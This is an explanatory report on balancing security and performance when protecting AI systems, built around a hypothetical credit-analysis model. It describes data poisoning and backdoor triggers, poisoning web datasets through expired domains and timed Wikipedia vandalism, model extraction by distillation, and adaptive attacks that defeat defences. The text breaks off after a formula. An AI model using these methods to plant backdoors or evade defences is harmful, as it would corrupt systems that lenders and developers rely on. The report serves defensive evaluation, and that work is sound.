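# The trade-off between performance and security in protecting AI systems against data poisoning, model theft and unauthorised access

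## What has to be protected and what protection can cost

AI security means protecting an AI system's data, its model and the machines it runs on from people who would tamper with them, copy them or use them without permission. The textbook chapter *Security & Privacy* covers data poisoning and model theft, among other dangers. A security control is any technical or organisational measure that makes an attack harder, easier to detect or less harmful, such as a password, a filter on training data or a log that someone reviews. Controls cost money, and many can also make the system less accurate, slower to update or less useful to the people who pay for it.

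### A model for reading company accounts

Suppose a company has spent fifteen years analysing the accounts of small businesses for banks. It holds the accounts, its analysts' notes on them and a record of which loans defaulted. It now wants to sell a language model that answers lenders' questions about borrowers' accounts.

The company starts with a foundation model, a language model that another developer has already trained on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It then fine-tunes the model, continuing the training on its own records until the model has learned the patterns of credit analysis. This makes those records training data. Training adjusts numbers inside the model called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

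Inference means running a trained model to get answers. The company keeps its weights on rented cloud servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. A bank's software sends a question with the borrower's accounts, and the company charges for the answer the model generates without ever giving the bank the weights.

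Many outsiders are involved in this arrangement, including the foundation model's developer, the clients who send in accounts and the cloud provider. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that different organisations often handle data collection, training and deployment in generative AI. They add that a weakness in a foundation model can affect every application built on it.

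### Three threats

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker needs only some influence over the data, such as that of a client who submits accounts or a contractor who labels them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a less direct route. Public datasets are often lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its contents. The planted share can be small, and researchers have poisoned models with as few as 250 documents.

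Some poisoning makes the model worse for everybody, and some changes its answer on a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A fraudster might submit dozens of healthy businesses' accounts with an odd phrase in the footnotes, then put the same phrase into the accounts of a failing business. The model processes all other accounts normally, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attack usually requires control over both the training data and the later input. Borrowers have both here because they write their own accounts. The company could also inherit a backdoor from a foundation model, since some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

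Model theft can mean copying a model's weights or copying its behaviour. To copy the weights, an attacker has to reach the files through an administrator's password, a dishonest employee or a forgotten backup. The attacker then has the whole product and can run it without paying, remove its safeguards and study it. Copying the behaviour takes only a customer account. Model extraction is the copying of a model's behaviour, or part of its weights, by sending it queries and studying the answers. The usual technique is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, class both kinds of theft as unauthorised model ownership and distinguish an identical copy from a surrogate built from queries. According to the research that Vassilev and colleagues review, queries do not yield an exact copy but can yield a different model that performs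 about as well on the task. Such a model is enough for a competitor, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a custom model for financial data analysis as an example of what a commercial rival might target.

Unauthorised access is the use of the model or the data without permission. An attacker can get in through a stolen API key, a software flaw or a user account that nobody closed when its owner left. The attacker may gain only a few thousand queries at someone else's expense, or may see the confidential accounts of every business in the archive.

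One of these threats can lead to another. Someone who steals a data engineer's credentials gains unauthorised access, which they can use to poison the model by adding records to the next round of fine-tuning, or to steal it by downloading the weights. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights and the design can mount stronger ones. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, include the recovery of training data among these attacks. They also cite experiments in which poisoning made it easier to tell whether a given record had been in the training set.

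The attackers need not be the same people. Duddu and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a model thousands of queries to find an input that fools it and discards the other answers, which a model thief would buy. Attacks can also interfere with each other; Wang and Luan mention a case where a backdoor made later extraction less effective. But the evidence generally favours judging a control by all the attacks it blocks. For example, better protection for the engineer's login also defends against poisoning.

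### Whether distillation is theft

Few people would object to calling the copying of a weights file "theft". AI companies also use the word for unauthorised distillation (many writers call it adversarial distillation), even when the copier has a paid account. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the practice as "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies worked to "illicitly extract" results from its models, in one of several campaigns that came to light that year. US security agencies took a similar position in a joint advisory in September, which CyberScoop reported as an accusation of illegal distillation.

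Legal analysts have trouble identifying what property a distiller steals. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that the distiller never obtains the weights or the source code, only the kind of answers any customer could get. Copyright does not protect those answers, because US law requires a human author. The Supreme Court left that rule standing in March 2026, as Tiwari (2026) recounts in *Learning or Extraction?*. According to *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, providers usually transfer ownership of the outputs to the user anyway. Patents are also a poor fit, because a model can behave like another without using a patented method.

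The remaining protection is trade secret law, and analysts disagree about whether it covers distillation. They argue over *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, yet the appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that taking it by bot could be improper. Tiwari thinks the ruling could help model owners, but only imperfectly, because a paying API customer has express permission to query the model. Sokhansanj sees the case as the outer limit of the trade secret argument, since it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* presents the companies' argument that the distiller extracts the learning inside the model, which the owner deliberately released only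 through controlled access.

Contract law gives the company in the example a stronger case if its terms forbid customers to train competing models. But the terms bind only those who accept them, so a rival who buys the answers from a middleman may not have broken any contract. Breaking terms of service is also generally not a computer crime. Sokhansanj thinks, however, that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could apply when someone a provider has cut off returns under a false name or through a proxy. On that reading, detecting and blocking a suspicious account improves the company's legal position as well as its defences. New legislation may not help much against a domestic rival. Tiwari reports that two bills before Congress cover only foreign actors, and that both were still in committee in November 2026.

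### The controls

Most security controls belong to one of four families. Encryption makes data or model weights unreadable to anyone without the key. It can protect them in storage, in transit between machines and, with more difficulty, in use. Digital signatures use related mathematics but leave a file readable and reveal any later change to it, which makes them useful against tampering with a dataset. Access management controls who can reach what, through passwords, permissions, the removal of old accounts and limits on how many queries a customer can send per hour.

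Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, so that staff or software can step in when, for example, one customer starts sending ten thousand questions a night on unrelated subjects. Auditing means examining the training data, the model and the access records at intervals or after an incident, to establish what happened and whether the other controls worked. Both depend on readable records, so they can conflict with protections that hide data. *Security & Privacy* warns that encryption may make a system harder to audit. A company that cannot read its customers' questions cannot search them for signs that someone is copying the model.

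Alongside these families, developers can change the AI system itself. They can remove suspect records from the training data or alter the training, for example with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the model. They can also restrict the outputs, so that the API returns an answer but leaves out the model's probabilities or its reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes while working towards an answer.

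It is easy to choose a protection that doesn't address the threat. Vassilev and colleagues stress that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it is designed to protect the records in the training set, not the model. They also caution that a determined and well-funded attacker can get round query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

### Three kinds of loss

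The downside of a control is what the system loses compared with the same system without it. If the system loses accuracy, it gives more wrong answers. For example, if the company adds differential privacy to its fine-tuning, the noise that hides individual borrowers can also obscure the rare patterns that show a business is failing.

Adaptability is how quickly and freely the company can retrain or change its system to suit new data and tasks. Suppose two people must approve every new batch of records. The model stays as accurate as it was at release, but when the tax rules change, it keeps applying the old ones for longer. A test on last year's accounts would not detect this loss.

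Utility is how much the system is worth to legitimate users. It depends on speed, price, features and how often a filter wrongly blocks honest requests. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. Vassilev and colleagues note that work on privacy typically measures utility as accuracy, so a paper that reports no loss of utility may describe a system that has become much slower.

In practice, a worse model is a very different problem from an equally good one that is slower or more expensive to run. For example, the company might run inference inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The model can still give the same answers, but more slowly or at a higher price. The company can make up some of the delay by adding servers, but that would not correct a model that has learned to misread accounts.

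| Control | Threat it mainly stops | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage and transit | Theft of weights; unauthorised reading of records | Utility: some delay and expense |
| Encryption or isolation during use | Spying by whoever operates the machine | Utility: slower, dearer inference |
| Access management | Unauthorised access, and the theft or poisoning that follows from it | Adaptability: waiting for permission |
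| Monitoring | Copying through queries; use of stolen accounts | Utility: honest users blocked |
| Auditing | Poisoning and misuse that went unnoticed | Adaptability: slower releases |
| Checking and removing training data | Data poisoning | Accuracy: good records lost |
| Changes to training | Data poisoning; leakage of training records | Accuracy |
| Restricting outputs | Copying through queries | Utility: fewer features |

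### The frontier

Whether a company has to accept such losses depends partly on how accurate and robust its system already is. Vassilev and colleagues explain this with a graph of accuracy against robustness to attack, where each way of building the system is a point. The outer edge of what is possible is called the Pareto front. A system inside the edge can become more robust without becoming less accurate. On the edge, improving one means giving up some of the other. There is usually no mathematically best point, so the owner has to decide which matters more for the intended use.

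Many real systems could probably be made much more secure without performing worse. For example, a company's former employees may still be able to log in, three engineers may share an administrator password, and the API may return probabilities that no customer has ever used. Fixing these problems takes some staff time, but customers get the same answers at the same speed. The losses that such a company fears from added security come from other measures, such as discarding every record whose origin it cannot confirm. Some of those records may be poisoned, but most will be genuine, and they may include the unusual businesses from which the model had most to learn.

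Theoretical work suggests that better engineering cannot remove every loss in performance caused by protection. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) analyses input-gradient regularisation, a training method that penalises sharp changes in a model's output when its input changes slightly. The method reduces the harm from poisoning but also limits how closely the model can fit its data, and the analysis finds this trade-off unavoidable. The paper also identifies conditions under which certain statistical tests cannot detect a backdoor, so a company cannot always avoid the trade-off by training normally and searching for backdoors afterwards. The trade-off does not apply to stolen passwords, which a company can guard against without changing how it trains the model.

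A control can leave accuracy unchanged but double the waiting time or delay every update by a month, and a graph of accuracy against robustness would not show either effect. Robustness scores are also hard to interpret. Vassilev and colleagues report that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an attack their designers had not foreseen, and they want researchers to attack their own defences before publishing a score.

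## How to measure what a security control costs

Suppose a vendor offers the credit-analysis company a tool that removes backdoors from trained models, and says it lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The company can't judge that figure until it knows which two systems the vendor compared. They should be identical except that the tool was applied to one of them.

### Running the system with and without the control

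The company should choose two metrics before anyone sees a result, so that nobody can later pick the ones that make the control look best. The task metric measures how well the system does its job, for example the share of test questions about borrowers' accounts that it answers correctly. The attack metric measures how well an attack works. It is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim.

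Delays and wrongly blocked requests need separate measures. For AI agents, which act through other software, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that measures how often an attack produces a harmful action, how much useful work the agent completes compared with an undefended one, how often the agent asks a person for approval, and how much overhead the control adds.

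The company then runs both versions on the same data and hardware and with the same random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Training the same model with another seed gives a slightly different accuracy, so a gap of half a point between two single runs could be luck. The seed can also make a much larger difference. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, planted the same standard backdoor in eleven models that differed only in their seeds. The trigger worked at least 94% of the time in eight of them, but only 37% to 75% of the time in the other three. A researcher who trained just one model would have had more than a one in four chance of testing a removal method on a backdoor that did not work reliably.

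The remedy is to repeat the comparison with several seeds. Each pair of runs gives one difference in the task metric. If *n* differences have a mean *d* and a standard deviation *s*, the 95% interval for the cost is

*d* ± *t* × *s* / √*n*

where *t* depends on the number of pairs and is about 2.23 for eleven. An interval from 0.3 to 0.7 points indicates a small but real cost. An interval from −1 to 2 points is compatible with a gain, no effect or a serious loss, and a vendor who reports it as "no cost" is claiming too much.

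Finally, someone has to attack the protected system, knowing how the control works. That is a harder test than most published controls have faced.

### How to remove a backdoor from a trained model

Research on backdoor removal shows how a comparison can be flawed even when the measurements are accurate. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reviews three techniques, and most removal methods use one of them.

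Fine-tuning to remove a backdoor uses a small set of trusted, clean examples. These examples don't reinforce the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, so the link can fade. Pruning switches off parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor. Fine-pruning switches off the parts that clean inputs barely activate, then uses fine-tuning to repair the damage from pruning. In unlearning, the defender searches for inputs that act like the unknown trigger, adds them to clean examples, and trains the model to give the right answers anyway.

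All three change weights that the model also uses on normal inputs, so they can make it less accurate. Researchers usually measure the drop by comparing a poisoned model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on inputs no attacker has altered) before and after the treatment. But some of that drop may come from treating a poisoned model, and some would have occurred in any model given the same treatment.

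### The never-poisoned twin

To separate the two, Xu and colleagues train a second model with the same recipe and seed but without the poison, then apply the same removal method to it. This model has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses comes from the method itself. They call this loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) had already recommended testing on clean models.

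Let *Q* be clean accuracy, *P* the poisoned model, *T* its twin, and *D*(*P*) and *D*(*T*) the same two models after the removal method. Then:

- Reported cost = accuracy of the poisoned model before, minus its accuracy after: *R* = *Q*(*P*) − *Q*(*D*(*P*))
- Twin's cost = accuracy of the twin before, minus its accuracy after: *C* = *Q*(*T*) − *Q*(*D*(*T*))
- Difference = reported cost minus twin's cost: *R* − *C*

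The main experiment used BackdoorBench, a public toolkit and leaderboard for backdoor research, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attack, BadNets, adds a small patch to a tenth of the training images and gives them all the same label. Xu and colleagues trained poisoned models and their twins with eleven seeds and applied eight removal methods to both. BackdoorBench cannot run without poisoned images, so the twins' training data included ten out of 50,000, too few to install the backdoor. In a check on some of the settings, using twins trained without any poisoned images changed the measured cost by at most 0.35 points.

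Fine-pruning shows why the second model matters. Its accuracies after treatment, shown here, follow from the starting accuracies and average losses in the study.

| | Before | After fine-pruning | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 91.64% | 91.86% | −0.22 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 92.66% | 1.05 |

After fine-pruning, a healthy model lost 1.05 points (bottom row), while the poisoned model gained 0.22 (top row). Counted as losses, the difference is −0.22 − 1.05 = −1.27 points. The poisoned model had started about two points lower, and the fine-tuning that follows pruning recovered some of that gap, so the top row alone understates the loss to a healthy model.

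The other methods varied widely:

| Method | How it works | Reported cost | Twin's cost (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on clean data | 1.01 | 0.13 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.88 |
| NAD | Fine-tunes with a cleaned copy as teacher | 2.10 | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.42) | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | Prunes, then fine-tunes | −0.22 | 1.05 (0.84 to 1.25) | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a trigger and repairs only if it finds one | 1.53 | 1.31 (0.10 to 2.51) | 0.22 |
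| ANP | Prunes the parts most sensitive to disturbance | 6.50 | 2.49 (0.39 to 4.60) | 4.01 |
| SAU | Unlearns simulated triggers | 1.39 | 2.70 (2.31 to 3.08) | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | Unlearns simulated triggers | 3.85 | 5.70 (3.99 to 7.42) | −1.85 |
| ABL | Retrains and unlearns suspiciously easy examples | 9.39 | 33.2 (29.1 to 37.3) | −23.8 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the clean twin's score by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, destroyed the model. ABL treats the examples a model learns most easily as poisoned, so when there was no poison it made the model unlearn good data. Neural Cleanse does little harm to clean models mainly because it usually leaves them unchanged. In a separate set of experiments, forcing its repair on clean twins lowered their score by 3.40 points, so the loss depends on how often its detector raises a false alarm.

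Xu and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to removing the backdoor. A poisoned model starts with lower accuracy, which can itself change how much accuracy a method takes away. To measure this effect, they made clean models that also started low, some by training them on wrong labels and others by giving them less data. Correcting for the low start with the wrong-label models attributed 64% of the average reported accuracy loss to removing the backdoor, while correcting with the models given less data attributed −3%. The twin's accuracy loss needs no such correction, because they measured it directly on a model with no backdoor to remove.

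The right figure for the company depends on how likely its model is to contain a backdoor. If that probability is *p*, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × *R*. The reported cost, *R*, is correct by itself only when *p* is 1. If the company knows that its model is poisoned, SAU costs less than NAD, at 1.39 points against 2.10. If it puts the chance at one in ten, NAD has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 0.51 points, compared with 2.57 for SAU. SAU has the lower expected cost only when the probability is above about 77%. With the BadNets attack, four pairs of methods switched order in this way, but Xu and colleagues could not confirm any such reversal with two other attacks. A buyer should therefore calculate the expected cost using figures for its own system instead of relying on the reported ranking.

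### An unfinished model makes removal look free

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the model can converge. For WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, BackdoorBench scheduled the first reduction for the hundredth pass through the data. But training ended after a hundred passes, so the reduction never happened. WaNet's designers had used the same schedule in a run of a thousand passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the run without adjusting the schedule.

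Fine-tuning such a model supplies some of the training it missed, so the removal method appears to improve it. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changing nothing else. They averaged the effect of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on never-poisoned twins:

| Settings | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls as it should |
|---|---|---|
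| WaNet | gain of 1.84 points | cost of 0.78 points |
| BadNets | gain of 2.08 points | cost of 0.50 points |

A difference of one line in the configuration file reversed the sign of the cost, whichever attack the settings were for. The sign depended on starting accuracy. Before treatment, the average accuracies of the four groups of twins differed by up to 3.1 points. Fine-tuning brought them all to roughly the same level, within 0.3 points of one another, so groups that started below that level gained accuracy and those that started above it lost accuracy.

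Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found that the error had affected two of them, whose claims that their defences did not reduce accuracy rested on the unfinished models. One of them, TSBD, had reported a higher average accuracy than the undefended models. In the rerun, it raised the accuracy of a never-poisoned twin by 1.11 points under the faulty training schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points under the proper one. The credit-analysis company could make the same mistake if it tested the vendor's tool on a half-trained copy of its model.

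The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. In a separate experiment, ten never-poisoned models lost 3.79 points after fine-pruning with 1% of the training data, and 0.28 points with 100%. A small company with few records it can vouch for should expect a loss closer to 3.79 points. A small loss can also mean that a method did very little. Gentle fine-tuning with 1% of the data lost only 0.28 points, but it failed to remove the backdoor from any of the ten matching poisoned models. The loss is therefore worth reporting only alongside the attack success rate that remains.

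These results cover small image models, and almost all the evidence comes from one toolkit. Xu and colleagues ran an exploratory check on language models but base no claim on it. *Plato's Form* (2026) provides some separate evidence for language models. It introduces a removal method, ProtoPurify, and also runs it on clean models. Accuracy also fell there, from 91.0% to 89.4% at recognising emotions and from 92.8% to 90.2% at telling positive reviews from negative ones. However, results on two short classification tasks are little guide to how the method would affect a model that has to explain a company's accounts.

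### Attacking the control again

An adaptive attacker knows the control and changes the attack to get round it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, gives a very simple example. The first layer of its defence looked for planted documents that repeated the user's question word for word, so the attacker left the question out. The defence then performed considerably worse than in the ordinary tests. The study notes that far stronger attacks exist and that available tools make them easy to mount.

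Attacks adapted to a specific defence can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve defences meant to stop users from getting a language model to break its rules, or outsiders from hiding instructions in the text it reads. For most of these defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large computing budgets, arguing that a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker's resources. A company with modest secrets may face weaker attackers, but it should not rely on that assumption for its security.

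Smaller failures can still change the decision about whether to use a control. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests whether an attacker can infer what was in the training data from the vocabulary a language model uses to split up text. It scores attacks on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Deleting the most revealing entries from the vocabulary cut the original attack's score to 0.548, close to guesswork, but attackers who knew about the deletion raised the score to between 0.653 and 0.694.

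Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that few gave running times or memory use. Researchers almost never tested against an attacker who knew the defence, and they tested over 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the reviewers tried selected defences on harder data and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

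Some controls still work against an attacker who knows about them. *Lethe* (2025) dilutes a language model's backdoor by merging in the weights of a clean model. In a test where the attacker prepared for this by first subtracting a clean model from the poisoned one, merging still cut the attack success rate from 99.70% to 8.59%. Trying to get past a defence can also damage the poisoned model. Against ProtoPurify, the simulated attacker strengthened the backdoor so that some of it would remain after treatment. Making it one and a half times as strong cut the model's clean accuracy on the emotion test to 48.3%, which a buyer would notice at once.

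An attacker may also poison a model again after its backdoor has been removed. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate in models treated by pruning, probably because pruning had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) ran a similar comparison on image models, and only its own method came close to ideal removal. The credit-analysis company retrains on clients' new records, so it should repeat the attack after an update, not only when it buys the tool.

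### Figures that hide a loss

Average accuracy can hide a large loss in a small group. If fishing businesses make up 2% of the company's test cases and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, the average falls by only 0.6 points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, reveals such a loss. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, used it to test defences that discard unusual training examples as possible poison, but genuine examples from minority groups also look unusual. In one case, worst-group accuracy fell from 55% to 41% when the defence removed the minority examples.

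Privacy controls can have the same fault. In a test described in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a filter meant to stop a model memorising individual records removed more examples from minority groups and lowered accuracy more for those groups. Pruning is especially suspect, because *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) treats its harm to rare classes as an established result. But the effect varies widely between methods. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compared ways to reduce the computation an image model needs by discarding parts of each picture. Most of the standard methods changed worst-group accuracy by less than about 7% of its original value, but one cut it by 36.7%.

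Some tests also give the defender help that a real one would not have. BackdoorBench sets how much ANP prunes by checking which setting best defeats the attack on the test images, but a company that suspects an unknown backdoor has no such images. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that a real defender could follow, the drop that ANP caused in the clean twin rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. They found a similar mistake in their own code, which had given the defender correctly labelled copies of the images that the attacker had mislabelled. After they fixed it, successful removals fell from 47 to 37 out of 48.

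Speed tests on an otherwise idle machine can understate how much a security control will slow a busy one. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* times its methods on one image at a time, which is a fair way to compare them but doesn't show how they would perform on a busy server, where requests queue. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to answer is *S* / (1 − *λS*), where *S* is the processing time per request and *λ* is the number of requests arriving per second. Suppose a control raises *S* from 0.10 to 0.11 seconds. With one request per second, the average time rises from 0.11 to 0.12 seconds, which no customer would notice. With eight per second, it rises from 0.50 to 0.92 seconds. For the same reason, the company should test encrypted hardware, with its protection on and off, at the load it expects on its busiest day.

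## Checking training data before it is used

A poisoned record does no harm until someone trains a model on it, so the credit-analysis company has its first chance to stop an attack when data arrives. It can record where each item came from, freeze the content so that later changes show up, remove duplicates, filter out suspicious items, and hold back a set of trusted records for testing. The first two steps barely reduce accuracy if the company keeps its own copy of the data. Filtering reduces it more and is much less reliable.

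### Origin, hashes and signatures

A record of origin, or provenance, lists who supplied an item, when and how it arrived, and who has since labelled or edited it. If the company later finds a planted phrase in one client's accounts, it can use the record to remove all of that client's data and retrain the model without it. It can also use the record to limit how much of the training data any one supplier provides. Provenance doesn't show whether a set of accounts is honest.

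To detect changes to a file, the company uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit in a balance sheet produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes computing and storing a fingerprint when a hospital scan arrives, then recomputing it at intervals to see whether the file has changed. Many systems still use an older function, MD5, because it is faster. MD5 can detect files corrupted by a failing disk, but attackers can build two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint, so it is a poor choice against poisoning.

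An intruder who can edit the archive may also be able to edit the list of hashes. The company can guard against this by signing the list with a private key that it stores elsewhere. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce a valid one for an altered list. Neither measure helps if the data was poisoned before it was hashed. If a client submits false accounts, for example, the hash can only show that they have not changed since it was computed.

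### Web pages that change after someone lists them

Web data needs more care because the developer often doesn't hold the original data. Copyright, privacy and storage costs are why many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures, perhaps years after the list's compilers saw them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and replaced 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 of those images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none.

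Hashes can stop this substitution. The compilers publish a hash of each image, and the downloading software discards any file that doesn't match. However, websites often resize, crop or recompress their own pictures, and each of these harmless changes alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original downloads from 2018:

| Images in Conceptual Captions 3M | Number |
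|---|---|
| In the original 2018 download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with a matching hash | 1.1 million |

A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those that a user could still download. Discarding them would stop almost no attacks. The researchers searched the dataset's larger domains for any that had changed owner and had altered images, and found one real case, a domain reseller serving advertisements.

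A perceptual hash tolerates more changes to an image because it summarises how the image looks. In tests described in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), the best method gave 97.9% of enlarged images exactly the same hash as the original. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

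A developer who can afford the storage and has the right to keep the files can avoid most of the loss by downloading everything once, hashing that copy and training only from it. Even a prompt download carries some risk, because domains can expire while a list is being compiled. Another image list, COYO-700M, took almost a year to compile, and on the day it came out an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

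Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach an article can vandalise the article just beforehand. Editors may undo the damage within minutes, but the snapshot still contains it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way if nothing else intervened, such as a ban on the attacker's account. They suggest holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. By their figures, editors reverse about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the wait would cut the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. This control reduces adaptability by delaying new data for a day, but it does not reduce accuracy. The credit-analysis company could similarly hold new accounts for a few weeks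 to give auditors and lenders time to report errors.

### Removing duplicates

A model learns more from text that it sees repeatedly, so an attacker can gain influence by submitting the same document many times. Hashes find exact copies without error. Near copies require approximate matching, which also removes items that only look similar. *MONET* (2026) describes a large image dataset from which about 21.6 million images were removed using perceptual hashes. It also reports false matches, because the hash records little more than a picture's overall layout. A bee and a coffee mug can match if each is small and sits on a plain background. The company might get similar false matches between small shops that use the same accounting template and have similar turnover.

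Removing duplicates does little against an attacker who varies the text, which is easy to do when the attack needs only a few hundred documents.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents an attacker needs to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

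A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it met the trigger and write normally otherwise. An attack counted as a success if it raised the unpredictability score of the model's text after the trigger by more than 50. The successful attacks raised it by over 200.

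The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their tokens, yet the attack worked about as well on them. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, large models are easier targets, because an attacker has more places to plant them in a bigger collection.

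The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the company's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. The company therefore can't rely on fifteen years of genuine accounts to cancel out the effect of a few dozen false ones.

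The study does not establish how much harm so few documents could do. Gibberish is easy to plant and notice, and a more complex behaviour, such as approving loans to one group of failing businesses, might need more examples. The researchers trained no model larger than 13 billion weights from scratch, and they did not show that a backdoor planted at that stage would survive the further training a developer does before release. In their small test, extra training almost eliminated the German backdoor from one model, and 100 extra examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But those examples were German questions with English answers, which directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not choose examples so well.

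### What a filter does to the attacker's budget

Suppose an attacker needs *S* poisoned documents to get through, and a filter catches a share *r* of the poison. The attacker then has to plant

*N* = *S* / (1 − *r*)

documents. If the attack needs 250 survivors and the filter catches 99%, *N* is 250 / 0.01 = 25,000. A filter that catches 90% raises the number only to 2,500, and one that catches half raises it to 500, so most of the protection comes from the last few percentage points.

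No borrower could add 25,000 sets of accounts to the company's archive unnoticed, but an attacker could more easily get that many items into a dataset collected from the web. At the prices Carlini and colleagues found, $60 worth of domains would have given an attacker control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

The formula also assumes that the filter catches every kind of poison equally well. An attacker who finds a kind that the filter misses would again need only 250.

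### Filters on text and on images

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested filters on poisoned examples that look like useful teaching material. Their attacker wants to steal the questions that other people contributed to a training set. The attacker submits ordinary mathematics problems, along with exchanges in which a user asks for a question on some topic and receives one of those problems in reply. Training on these exchanges makes a model more likely to recite other contributors' questions too. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of those questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

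The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones. They tried three detectors of unusual text, each on the questions, the answers and the two together, and also asked a language model to judge every example. They scored these ten configurations by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really poisoned) with recall (the share of the poison that the filter catches):

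F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

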